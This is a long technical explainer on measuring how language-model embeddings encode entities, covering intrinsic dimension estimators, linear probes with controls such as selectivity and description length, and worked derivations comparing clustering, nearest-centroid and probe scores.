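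Probeless was usually the most effective ranking in these tests, although it did worse than the others at classification. For Spanish number at layer 12, moving 80 coordinates selected by Probeless produced the intended change in 40% of predictions, while moving 140 selected by the Gaussian ranking produced it in 16%. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses, but that the two are not the same.

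However, the design of the test may exaggerate the advantage of Probeless. The intervention moves each coordinate in proportion to the distance between the class centroids, and Probeless selects the coordinates where that distance is largest, which are the ones the intervention moves furthest. The comparison between the linear and Gaussian rankings is less affected by this problem, and it supports the paper's conclusion. The Gaussian ranking did well in classification with small sets of coordinates but usually came last at changing the model's predictions.

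### Estimating intrinsic dimension from two neighbours

If every point lies on one slanted line through a 768-dimensional space, the intrinsic dimension is 1, even though all 768 coordinates may vary. Rotating the data doesn't change the intrinsic dimension, but it can change the number of coordinates an intrinsic probe counts, which depends on the choice of axes.

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues introduced TwoNN ("two nearest neighbours"), a widely used estimator of intrinsic dimension, in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2017). For each point, it computes the ratio μ = r₂/r₁, where r₁ and r₂ are the distances to the nearest and second-nearest neighbours.

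Suppose that the points near a given mention lie on a *d*-dimensional surface and are evenly scattered as far as its second neighbour. The first neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius r₂. The ratio μ exceeds some number *m* only if the first neighbour lies within a smaller ball of radius r₂/m. Volume grows with the *d*-th power of the radius, so the smaller ball has m^(−d) times the volume of the larger one, and

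P(μ > m) = m^(−d)

The formula no longer depends on the density of the points, so crowded and sparse regions of mentions give the same distribution of ratios, provided that the density is roughly constant within each small neighbourhood.

The formula implies that half of the ratios are larger than 2^(1/d). This typical ratio is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.07 in ten and 1.007 in a hundred. Turning it round gives d = log 2 / log μ, the estimate that Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, gives for the case of a single observed ratio. With N points, the maximum-likelihood estimate is

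d = N / Σ log μᵢ

which appears in this form in *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024). Suppose that five mentions have ratios of 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8 and 3.0. Their natural logarithms are 0.10, 0.26, 0.41, 0.59 and 1.10, which add up to 2.45, so the estimate is 5/2.45, or about 2.0. The single ratio of 3.0 supplies almost half of the total.

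Facco and colleagues reduce this sensitivity by fitting a line to the sorted ratios and leaving out the largest tenth. They tested the procedure on artificial datasets of 2,500 points. The estimated dimension was 13.91 for a 14-dimensional cube and 2.01 for a Swiss roll, a flat sheet curled up in three dimensions. For a 20-dimensional dataset with many extreme values, the estimate was 22.16, compared with 6.05 when they kept all the ratios.

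### Noise, scale and Gride

The intrinsic dimension of a dataset can depend on the scale at which it is measured. TwoNN uses the smallest distances in the data, so slight noise in many directions can inflate its estimate. More data can make this worse because neighbours are closer together. Facco and colleagues demonstrated the effect with 50,000 points on a flat plane, to which they added tiny random shifts in 20 directions. Their samples of about 1,000 points gave the correct dimension of 2, while larger samples gave higher values. Facco and colleagues recommend repeating the estimate on samples of different sizes and looking for a range of sizes where it stays constant.

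Gride, which Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, reaches larger scales without discarding data. It replaces the first and second neighbours with more distant ones, often the *k*-th and the 2*k*-th. The reasoning about volumes carries over, and the ratio μ of the two distances has the density

p(μ) = d (μ^d − 1)^(k−1) / [B(k, k) μ^((2k−1)d+1)]

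where B is the beta function, a standard normalising constant. With k = 1 this is the TwoNN formula. For larger *k* there is no simple expression for the best *d*, but a computer can find it quickly because the likelihood has a single peak.

Doimo compared the two approaches on a one-dimensional spiral of 20,000 points with added noise. When TwoNN was applied to progressively smaller samples, it still favoured two dimensions over one at a typical neighbour distance of four times the noise. Gride already favoured one dimension at about three times the noise, because distances to farther neighbours fluctuate less in relative terms. However, Gride requires the density to be even over a larger region.

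With entity data, the choice of *k* also changes what the estimate describes. If each entity has about 20 mentions, a mention's 32nd and 64th neighbours mostly belong to other entities, even when the model separates entities perfectly, so the estimate describes how entities are arranged relative to one another. An estimate based on the first two neighbours is more likely to describe how mentions of a single entity vary.

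### What the estimates track in neural networks

Nearest-neighbour methods tend to underestimate high intrinsic dimensions. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that this error grows drastically with the true dimension. Their more basic objection is that the estimates rise in the early layers of many networks, although the true dimension can't rise from one layer to the next. Most network layers are Lipschitz functions, which can stretch distances only by a limited factor, so they can't turn a two-dimensional sheet into a solid.

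The exact intrinsic dimension is even less useful for language models, because it is zero for the embeddings at every layer. A model has a finite vocabulary, so there are only finitely many texts of a given length, and a finite set of points has dimension zero.

Schulte and Rügamer then looked for what drives the estimates, using 10,000 text prompts and three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In the early layers, embeddings moved away from each other, and the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushes the ratios towards 1. If a first neighbour at distance 1.0 and a second at 1.2 both move 4 units further away, the ratio falls from 1.2 to 1.04, and the single-ratio estimate rises from 3.8 to 17.7. The number of coordinates can't explain the pattern, because it is 4,096 at every layer of these models. The estimates closely followed an entropy score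 that is high when the variance is spread evenly over many directions. Schulte and Rügamer suggest reading the estimates as a measure of that spread, though the evidence for this is mostly the similarity of the two curves.

Their proof rules out treating the estimates as the exact dimension of a surface, but the estimates have other uses. Facco and colleagues wanted to count the directions in which data vary by a meaningful amount, and this number can increase. For example, if points fill a square sheet 1 unit wide and 0.001 units thick, a layer that multiplies the thickness by 1,000 turns the sheet into a cube. The exact dimension is 3 before and after, but an estimate at a practical scale would rise from 2 to 3, reflecting a real change in the data. Such estimates remain useful if researchers state the scale and the sample size.

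Other recent work tries to correct the errors. Hadfield proposes a measure based on how much the data vary along each direction, and lists properties that any sensible estimator should have, such as giving *m* when the data vary equally in exactly *m* directions. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, build on an older method called DANCo. DANCo simulates evenly scattered points in 1, 2, 3 and more dimensions, and picks the dimension whose distances and angles best match those of the real data. Each simulation has as many points as the real data, so errors caused by having too few points affect both.

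Huang and colleagues replaced DANCo's distance measure, which relies on the first neighbour, with Gride's ratio. This cut the average error from 27.7% to 17.6% on 24 artificial surfaces with substantial noise. They also found that large differences in vector length can badly distort the angles. For a test dataset with 70 true dimensions, the standard calibration gave an estimate of 22.8, which rose to 71.9 after they removed the length differences. A calibration that ignores shifts in the average angle gave 66.7 without that correction. In four image networks, the two calibrations differed by 100 to 214 dimensions at the layer where the estimate peaked. Absolute values for real embeddings are therefore very uncertain, especially when researchers haven't checked how much the vectors differ in length.

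### Dimension of the data and dimension of the label

Even a perfect estimate of intrinsic dimension would not show whether a model separates entities. Randomly shuffling the entity labels would leave the estimate unchanged, while purity and probe accuracy would fall sharply. The mentions of two entities could also be mixed together along a single line, giving an intrinsic dimension of 1 and no separation.

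The distance between classes can also change without affecting the estimate. If every mention's two nearest neighbours belong to its own entity, moving the entities further apart does not change any of the TwoNN ratios. Entities can also be well separated when the dimension is high. The two in the earlier example scatter in all 4,096 dimensions but hardly overlap.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, measured both kinds of dimension in the same embeddings. They labelled the embeddings by whether an answer was correct, rather than by entity. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions, and each had a correct and an incorrect answer. They gave these to 11 language models and took the embedding of the last token. They then used partial least squares to find directions along which the embeddings vary together with the labels, and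 trained a classifier on different numbers of these directions.

Performance peaked between 2 and 8 dimensions in every model. In GPT-2, the classifier ranked a random correct answer above a random incorrect one 76% of the time with three dimensions, but only 62% with 32, because the extra directions added mostly noise. The embeddings had an estimated intrinsic dimension of 8 to 12 at the best layer for detecting correctness. Cho and colleagues conclude that the signal occupies a small part of the space in which the data vary.

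Intrinsic dimension predicted that signal poorly. Local estimates of it, made without labels, scored only 0.51 to 0.58 at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers, where 0.5 is chance. Lower dimension was associated with better detection, but it accounted for only 18% of the variation in detection scores.

The two ranges are hard to compare directly because the first counts linear directions chosen using labels, while the second counts local directions on a surface that may curve through many more dimensions. Nearest-neighbour estimates also tend to be too low, so the true gap could be larger.

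A label may need fewer dimensions than the number at which the score peaks. Cho and colleagues found that comparing an embedding's distances to two centroids, one for correct and one for incorrect answers, worked about as well as a trained probe. This comparison depends only on the embedding's position along the line joining the centroids, which is a single direction. In GPT-2, one dimension gave a score of 0.72, compared with 0.76 at the peak. The additional dimensions may mainly help the method find the right direction.

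They also tested how many dimensions affect the prediction by swapping part of the embedding between correct and incorrect examples. Across the five models, swaps worked best with one to five dimensions. This is stronger evidence than the classifier results that the signal occupies few dimensions, but correctness is a label with only two values. The centroids of 7,800 entities can span up to 7,799 directions, so the result for correctness gives little reason to expect that entities also need few dimensions.

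## Linear probes and their controls

A linear probe, unlike an intrinsic probe, uses every coordinate of an embedding at once, so it can show that a label is recoverable without showing how many dimensions encode it.

### Training and testing a probe

For entities, the procedure has five steps.

1. Freeze the model, so that training the probe can't change the embeddings.
2. Run the texts through the model and store one vector per mention at the chosen layer, together with its entity label.
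3. Split the mentions into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set.
4. Fit the probe to the training set.
5. Score its predictions on the test set, then repeat the process for the other layers.

The usual probe is multinomial logistic regression. It learns a list of weights wₑ and a constant bₑ for each entity *e*, and converts the resulting totals into probabilities:

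p(e | h) = exp(wₑ · h + bₑ) / Σᵤ exp(wᵤ · h + bᵤ)

Here wₑ · h is the weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, and the sum in the denominator runs over all entities *u*. If three entities have totals of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training looks for the weights that minimise

Loss = −Σᵢ log p(eᵢ | hᵢ) + λ Σₑ |wₑ|²

The first term is large when the probe gives the correct entities low probabilities. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This loss has no local minima in which training could get stuck, so, unlike with k-means, the result doesn't depend on the starting point. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) uses ridge regression, a similar method with an exact solution that can be calculated directly.

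### What a probe score measures

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes to measure how linearly separable the classes are at each layer of an image network. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into categories, probe error fell almost steadily, from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% after the last block of layers. No layer can add information about the image that the pixels lacked, so the error fell because the layers made that information easier for a linear classifier to use.

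A high score on held-out mentions therefore shows that a linear rule can recover the label, but the label may still account for little of the variation in the embeddings. In the earlier example of two entities whose centroids lie 10 units apart amid scatter in 4,096 dimensions, the difference between the entities accounts for only about 0.6% of the total variance, yet a probe that found the right direction would almost never be wrong. A high score also doesn't show that the model uses the information, as Antverg and Belinkov found when they altered informative coordinates.

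A low score is also ambiguous, because the hidden states may contain the information in a nonlinear form. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small transformer on modular division, with a nonlinear output stage in place of the usual linear one. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%.

### Random labels and selectivity

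A probe can also score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang measured this with random labels in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the embeddings of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising which one belongs to each word. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

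| Probe on ELMo's first contextual layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The neural network is barely more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags but far better at memorising random ones, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes. However, a linear probe that learns 71% of random tags can also memorise a lot.

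The table also shows the effect of regularisation, or restricting a probe so that it doesn't fit accidental patterns. Limiting the probe to 10 dimensions raised selectivity and barely lowered accuracy. Smaller training sets and a penalty on large weights could also help. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular method at the time but didn't reliably make the neural probes more selective.

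Li and Subramani applied the control to 25 language models. At the middle layer of Llama 3 8B, a linear probe identified a word's inflection, such as past tense, with 97% accuracy and a selectivity of 48 points. It identified the base word, such as "walk" for "walked", with 80% accuracy but a selectivity of only 15 points. Li and Subramani attribute the accuracy on base words mostly to surface correlations. However, selectivity for base words would be low in any case, because a probe that recognises the form "walked" can learn both its base word and its random label.

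Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) make a similar criticism of the control in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, arguing that pure memorisation is the best way to solve a control task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so context never matters. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity on two grammatical tasks, because word identity was easier to read from the embeddings than the true labels. In such cases, selectivity partly measures how clearly the model encodes word identity, and a negative value does not mean that the grammatical information is absent.

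A better control targets the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on them, with the same penalty on large weights as the real probes. All 50 real probes beat their controls. The average margin was 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1.

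A probe that identifies entities could rely on the name alone instead of the context. To control for this, researchers could shuffle the labels within each name, for example among the 51 mentions of "Oxford". A probe trained on the shuffled labels could still be right on about 51% of the "Oxford" mentions by always answering with the city, which accounts for 26 of them. Any higher accuracy with the real labels would have to come from context.

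### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. They imagine a sender who knows the labels and a receiver who has only the embeddings, and count the bits needed to transmit the labels. In the version that is easier to implement, the online code, the two parties train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block:

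L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | embeddings)

Here K is the number of classes, t₁ is the size of the first block, which the sender transmits without a probe, and pᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first *i* blocks.

Suppose there are 1,000 mentions of four equally likely entities, so that encoding each label takes 2 bits without a probe. The first 100 labels take 200 bits. If the probe then gives the correct entity a probability of 0.5 for the next 300 mentions, each label takes 1 bit. If that probability rises to 0.9 for the last 600, each label takes 0.15 bits, and the total is about 591 bits instead of 2,000. A probe that learned nothing from the first 100 labels but was equally good on the last 600 would have the same final accuracy, but its total would be about 891 bits because it needed more data to reach that accuracy.

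Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a neural probe. On ELMo's context-independent word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the description length was much greater for the random tags, at 302 kilobits against 173. Across ten probe settings, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten.

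*Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) adapts the method to compare languages with datasets of different sizes, dividing the code length without a probe by the code length with one. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) adds a control task, on the reasoning that a selective probe should shorten the code for the real labels but not for the control labels.

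Description length would be harder to interpret for entities. With about 7,800 entities, encoding each label takes 12.9 bits without a probe. Voita and Titov's first block is 0.1% of the data, which would be about 160 of the mentions that Sakata and colleagues collected, so most entities wouldn't appear in it. Even after an eighth of the data, the probe would have been trained on fewer than three mentions of an average entity. The early blocks would take many bits to encode however well the model separated entities, so researchers should compare code lengths only on the same data.

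### Untrained networks and surface words

Another way to check a probe is to train it on the embeddings of a network with random weights. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's trained word vectors through an untrained network, and a linear probe on the output reached 96.3% accuracy at predicting parts of speech, compared with 96.6% for a probe on ELMo's trained second layer. Random weights mix the words of a sentence together but leave each word recognisable, and knowing the word is usually enough to guess its part of speech.

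Voita and Titov found the same problem with labels for 18 entity types, such as location. Their probe scored 95.0% on a trained ELMo layer and 93.5% on a random one. The description lengths differed more clearly, at 27 kilobits for the trained layer and 35 for the random one. An entity-type probe can therefore score highly even when most of its accuracy does not come from training the layers above the word vectors.

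In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) mainly measure how recoverability differs between trained and random weights. Their probes reconstruct a layer's input in nine image networks instead of predicting a label. Training raised recoverability in some places but not in others. Replacing the linear probe with a much larger nonlinear one left the sign of the difference unchanged in 18 of 20 cases, so the comparison depended little on the choice of probe.

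A surface-word baseline replaces the embeddings with information about the words alone. Scivetti and Schneider (2025), in *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT*, tested whether BERT's embeddings distinguish expressions such as "day to day" from chance sequences such as "plastic to plastic" in "sticking plastic to plastic". The training and test sets shared no nouns. Logistic regression on BERT's embeddings was more than 90% accurate by layer 5, compared with about 68% for a classifier that received only a fixed vector for the noun. A control with random labels stayed near chance. The noun-only result shows that the choice of noun partly predicts the label, so the gap between the two classifiers is better evidence that BERT encodes the construction than the 90% accuracy alone.

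### What is different about entities

Hewitt and Liang had 45 classes and about 950,000 training words, while Sakata and colleagues had about 7,800 entities and 160,000 mentions. With vectors of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe for those entities would need about 32 million weights, or 200 per mention. A linear probe can fit any labels when there are few training points relative to the number of coordinates, so its score on the training set means little.

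Compressing the embeddings to 20 dimensions with LDA before probing, as Sakata and colleagues did, cuts the number of weights to about 156,000. The LDA has to be fitted only to the training mentions, because otherwise the test labels influence the space in which the probe is tested.

If a researcher splits mentions at random, most names in the test set also occur in the training set. The probe can then learn that "Ohio" means the state and label 198 of 210 mentions correctly without using context. Holding out whole wordings prevents this, for example by training on "Māori All Blacks" and testing on "New Zealand Maori Rugby". Near-identical names such as "Emmy" and "Emmys" should go on the same side of the split. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) similarly keeps all forms of an ordinary word together.

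Holding out wordings tests only whether the probe can group different names for the same entity. It can't include entities with a single name, because the probe would have no training examples for them. It doesn't test whether the probe can separate the two Oxfords, because that requires mentions of "Oxford" in both the training and test sets. Researchers need a second test for ambiguous names, in which they calculate the probe's accuracy on each name and compare it with the accuracy of always choosing that name's most common entity.

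Different names for the same entity can also share parts, such as "Obama" and "Barack Obama", so a probe could succeed on held-out wordings partly because of spelling. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a baseline classifier on strings of three to five characters from the text instead of hidden states. Applying this baseline to entity names would show how much of the probe's success could come from spelling.

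**Accuracy and macro F1.** Common entities dominate accuracy, as they do purity. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each entity. An entity's F1 combines precision (the share of the probe's predictions of that entity that are correct) with recall (the share of the entity's mentions that the probe finds). A probe that always labels "Ohio" as the state is 94% accurate on that name. Its F1 is 0.97 for the state and 0 for the river, so its macro F1 is 0.49.

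The difference matters because Li and Subramani found that rare words and rare inflections caused most of their probes' errors. But an entity with five mentions might have only one in the test set, so a single prediction would determine its recall. Reporting both scores, along with the number of test mentions per entity, avoids hiding either problem.

### Decodability in an arithmetic study

In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (November 2026), Kumar, Prasad and colleagues suggest that a successful probe should count for little on its own. They gave two-digit addition and multiplication problems to GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, and examined the embedding of the final equals sign at five layers. They tested 108 concepts, including the digits of each number, the carries, and simple properties such as parity. Each combination of model, layer and concept formed a "cell", for a total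 of 1,620.

The concept was decodable in 1,445 cases (89%), but the directions for different concepts overlapped heavily. Depending on the model and task, 78% to 91% of concept pairs were closer together than expected by chance.

The overlap comes partly from the arithmetic itself. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer follows from 3 × 7 = 21, which also determines the carry. A probe for the last digit could therefore succeed by reading the product 21. Kumar and colleagues tested for this by fitting a geometric shape to each concept's embeddings, removing the directions of related concepts, and fitting the shape again. In 81% of the 1,330 cells they could test, the evidence for the shape did not rise after this removal, and they classed the shape as inherited from the related concepts. Only 46 cells passed all their tests, which also required strong evidence for the shape and an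 effect on the model's output when they removed it.

These results are good evidence that concepts are easy to decode when their labels are closely related, but the 89% figure rests on a weak definition of "decodable". Kumar and colleagues computed a centroid for each value of a concept and called the concept decodable if the centroids varied more along at least one direction than in 99% of random reshufflings of the labels. With thousands of problems, a tiny difference between centroids can pass this test even if a classifier would often be wrong on new problems. The count of 46, by contrast, is strict, because the arithmetic made an inherited verdict likely for some concepts, including the last digit of the answer.

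Held-out accuracy is a harder test, and with suitable controls a probe can fail it. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), control probes for parity, where chance is 50%, scored between 49.8% and 50.2% on shuffled labels, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) probed five versions of a vision-language model for the answers to multiple-choice questions about images. Selectivity was above 25 points at one position in the input and below 10 points at another, a difference that would not appear if probes could find any information at any position.

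Barez and colleagues go further, writing that high selectivity indicates that the embeddings genuinely encode the property. That is too strong, because randomizing the labels breaks their link to related properties as well as to the property of interest. For example, a probe for the last digit of a product would easily score higher than one trained on random labels, even if it was using only the product itself, such as 21.

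A probe might similarly separate Oxford University from the city of Oxford by detecting whether a sentence is about research. Researchers could check for this by shuffling the labels only among mentions of "Oxford" in texts on the same topic, or by testing the probe on sentences where the topic is misleading, such as one about a laboratory that the city council owns.

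## When the measures must agree and when they can differ

A perfect score on one measure sometimes guarantees a perfect score on another. In other cases, one measure can be close to 1 while another is at chance for the same embeddings. Derivations and calculations in this section are original unless the text names a source.

### Nearest-centroid clusters as a linear classifier

Let bₑ be the centroid of entity *e*. The procedure of Sakata and colleagues puts a mention *x* in the cluster of *e* if |x − bₑ|² is smaller than |x − bᵤ|² for every other entity *u*. Multiplying out both sides and cancelling |x|² leaves

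bₑ · x − |bₑ|²/2 > bᵤ · x − |bᵤ|²/2

Each side is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant, as in a linear probe. The procedure is therefore a linear probe with the centroids as its weights, and its boundaries are flat. Own-cluster inverse purity is this probe's training accuracy, because it is measured on the same mentions that supplied the centroids.

If inverse purity is 1, the entities in the dataset are linearly separable. If it is 0.8, some linear rule classifies at least 80% of the dataset's mentions correctly, but neither guarantee extends to new mentions.

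Purity can't be lower than inverse purity with these clusters, because it counts the largest class in each cluster even if the cluster is named after another entity. But if purity is 1, inverse purity must be 1 too. There are as many clusters as entities, so each entity then has exactly one cluster to itself. That cluster must be the one named after that entity, because an entity's mentions have a smaller average squared distance to their own centroid than to any other point.

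Most of this argument also applies to k-means when K equals the number of entities. K-means boundaries are flat, so a purity of 1 again proves that the entities are linearly separable. A purity of 1 doesn't prove this when there are more clusters than entities.

### When a linear probe succeeds and clustering fails

The converse is false, because linearly separable entities can have a low inverse purity. Suppose two equally common entities have true centroids at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and their mentions follow Gaussian distributions with a standard deviation of 10 along x and 0.3 along y.

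A linear probe can classify each mention by the sign of y alone. It fails only when a mention lies more than 3.3 standard deviations from its entity's mean along y, so its accuracy is about 0.9996. K-means with two centres cuts the cloud across its long axis, because that reduces the squared distances most. Each cluster then contains nearly equal numbers of the two entities, so purity is about 0.5.

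The nearest-centroid rule would match the probe if it had the true centroids. But with 100 mentions per entity, each estimated centroid has a standard error of 1 along x. The difference between the two centroids along x should be 0, but its standard error is 1.4, while the true difference along y is only 2. The boundary is perpendicular to the line joining the centroids, so this error tilts it, and the wide spread along x puts many mentions on the wrong side. An error of 1.4 lowers accuracy on new mentions to 0.56, and the median accuracy over repeated samples is about 0.58. Inverse purity is typically slightly higher, at about 0.60, because it is a training accuracy. Each entity would need about 53,000 mentions for an error of one standard error to leave accuracy at 0.99.

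An intrinsic probe would find the whole label in one coordinate, y, although the data have an intrinsic dimension of 2.

More data doesn't always help. If each entity's cloud is rotated by 10 degrees around its centroid, the wide spread is no longer at right angles to the line between the centroids. The nearest-centroid rule then reaches only 0.71 even with the true centroids, while the best linear rule still reaches 0.9995. *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (2026) reports that variation within a class is similarly correlated with the positions of the class centroids in pretrained models. Removing only that correlation raised nearest-centroid accuracy to about 100%.

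### Rescaling by within-class covariance

LDA corrects for this by measuring distances relative to the spread within classes. In the first example, dividing x by 10 and y by 0.3 gives both entities a spread of 1 in every direction and moves their centroids to (0, 3.33) and (0, −3.33). All the methods then agree.

| Method | Original coordinates | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear rule, accuracy | 0.9996 | 0.9996 |
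| Nearest centroid, 100 mentions each, median accuracy on new mentions | 0.58 | 0.9996 |
| K-means with two clusters, purity | 0.5 | 0.9996 |

In general, let Δ be the difference between two class centroids and Σ the within-class covariance, which both classes share. The nearest-centroid rule weights the coordinates by Δ, and the best linear rule for Gaussian classes weights them by Σ⁻¹Δ. Rescaling the space so that Σ becomes the identity matrix makes the two rules the same. The distance between the centroids in the rescaled space is the Mahalanobis distance *s*, where

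s² = Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ

For two equally common classes, the best accuracy is Φ(s/2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. Here *s* is 6.67, which gives the 0.9996 above.

With two equally common classes, whitening also makes the linear probe with the smallest squared error draw the same boundary as the nearest-centroid rule. Whitening doesn't need labels, because it rescales the data so that their overall covariance, rather than the covariance within classes, is the identity matrix. *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* (2026) proves that the probe's weights then equal half the difference between the class centroids. With more than two classes, rescaling by the overall covariance and rescaling by the covariance within classes can lead to different nearest-centroid rules.

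Rescaling is difficult with 4,096-number embeddings because their covariance matrix has about 8.4 million separate entries to estimate. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026) tested a version of LDA that shrinks the estimated covariance towards a simpler matrix. On embeddings from E5-Mistral, it beat the nearest-centroid rule in all 16 settings, by 7.1 percentage points on average, and a tuned linear probe by 3.1 points. On embeddings from BGE-large, it did worse than the nearest-centroid rule in all 16. Rescaling therefore helps most when the original distances separate the classes poorly, and it can make results worse when they already separate them well.

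LDA can also discard information when it keeps only a few directions. *Supervised Dimensionality Reduction Revisited* (Kumar, Karhana and colleagues, 2026) applied LDA to image embeddings before training a probe. Accuracy rose in 11 of 12 configurations with broad categories, by up to 4.5 points, but LDA could discard subtle cues when the categories were finely divided. Entities that share a name are closer to the finely divided categories.

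### When clustering succeeds and a linear probe fails

Suppose the embeddings form four tight clusters of equal size at the corners of a square. Entity A has the clusters at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and entity B has those at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). This is the XOR pattern, in which the label depends on whether the two coordinates have the same sign.

K-means with four centres finds the clusters, so purity is 1. Neighbourhood overlap is also 1 if each cluster has more than *k* mentions. A linear rule gets at most 0.75, because no straight line can classify more than three of the four clusters correctly. A trained probe does worse and performs at chance. Both entities have their centroid at (0, 0), so the result from *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* gives the probe weights of zero, and logistic regression ends up with the same weights.

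Reporting other measures alongside purity would reveal part of the problem. Best-match inverse purity is 0.5 because each entity is split across two clusters, and ARI is also 0.5. If the researcher had set K to the number of entities, each k-means cluster would have contained half of each entity's points, and purity would have been 0.5.

In thousands of dimensions, this failure requires a special arrangement of the cluster centres. A flat boundary can divide four centres under any labelling if they don't lie in a single plane. The XOR pattern occurs when embeddings store two features along separate directions and have no direction for their combination.

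### How high dimension inflates scores

High dimension can also make meaningless labels look separable. Suppose every mention has a random embedding with *d* independent coordinates of variance 1, and each label has *m* mentions. The centroid of another label is the average of *m* unrelated vectors, so it adds 1/m to the variance of each difference. A mention's own centroid is closer because it includes the mention. The expected squared distances are

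Own centroid: d(1 − 1/m)

Any other centroid: d(1 + 1/m)

The gap between them is 2*d*/*m*, which grows in proportion to *d*, while random fluctuations grow only with the square root of *d*. As *d* increases, every mention ends up closest to its own centroid, so purity and inverse purity both approach 1. This explains why the random baseline of Sakata and colleagues scores almost zero in few dimensions and close to 1 in many.

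For 7,800 labels with 20 mentions each, a normal approximation gives an inverse purity below 0.01 in 20 dimensions, about 0.5 in 300 and 0.99 in 768. GPT-2's embeddings have 768 dimensions, so a score near 1 for them is not evidence that the model separates entities.

Held-out centroids, computed from one set of mentions and used to score another, remove the effect. The expected distance is then d(1 + 1/m) to every centroid, including the correct one, so random embeddings score at chance. Leaving each mention out of its own centroid is simpler but slightly overcorrects. The correct centroid then averages one fewer mention than the others, so it is noisier and slightly farther away, and random embeddings score just below chance.

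### Cover's count of separable labellings

Linear probes have the same weakness on their training data. In 1965, Thomas Cover calculated how many of the 2^p ways to divide *p* points into two classes a flat boundary can produce. His result requires the points to be in general position, meaning they have no special alignments, such as three points in a plane that lie on one line. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) notes that random points almost always meet this condition.

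Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count by adding one point at a time. Let C(p, N) be the number of labellings of *p* points in *N* dimensions that a flat boundary through the origin can separate. If such a boundary can pass exactly through a new point, shifting it slightly either way puts the point in either class, so one old labelling becomes two. If no boundary can, the old labelling gives only one new one. Forcing a boundary through a given point uses up one dimension of freedom, so the first case occurs C(p, N − 1) times. Therefore

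C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1)

and the solution is

C(p, N) = 2 Σᵢ₌₀ᴺ⁻¹ (p − 1 choose i)

A linear probe also has a constant term, so its boundary need not pass through the origin. This is equivalent to adding one dimension, so N = d + 1. For four points in a plane, the formula gives 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the other two are the XOR patterns.

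In d dimensions, a linear rule can fit every labelling of up to d + 1 points and exactly half of the labellings of 2(d + 1) points. With 4,096 dimensions, 2(d + 1) is 8,194. The probability that a random labelling is linearly separable drops sharply around that number, from about 98% for 8,000 points to about 1% for 8,400.

Entity data can be linearly separable far beyond this limit. In 4,096 dimensions, the 156,000 random mentions in the earlier example would have an inverse purity of 1 and therefore be linearly separable into all 7,800 labels. Most of the labellings in Cover's count divide the points roughly in half, and a group of 20 is much easier to separate from the rest. Perfect separation of the training mentions therefore means very little for entities, even in a dataset that is large by Cover's standard.

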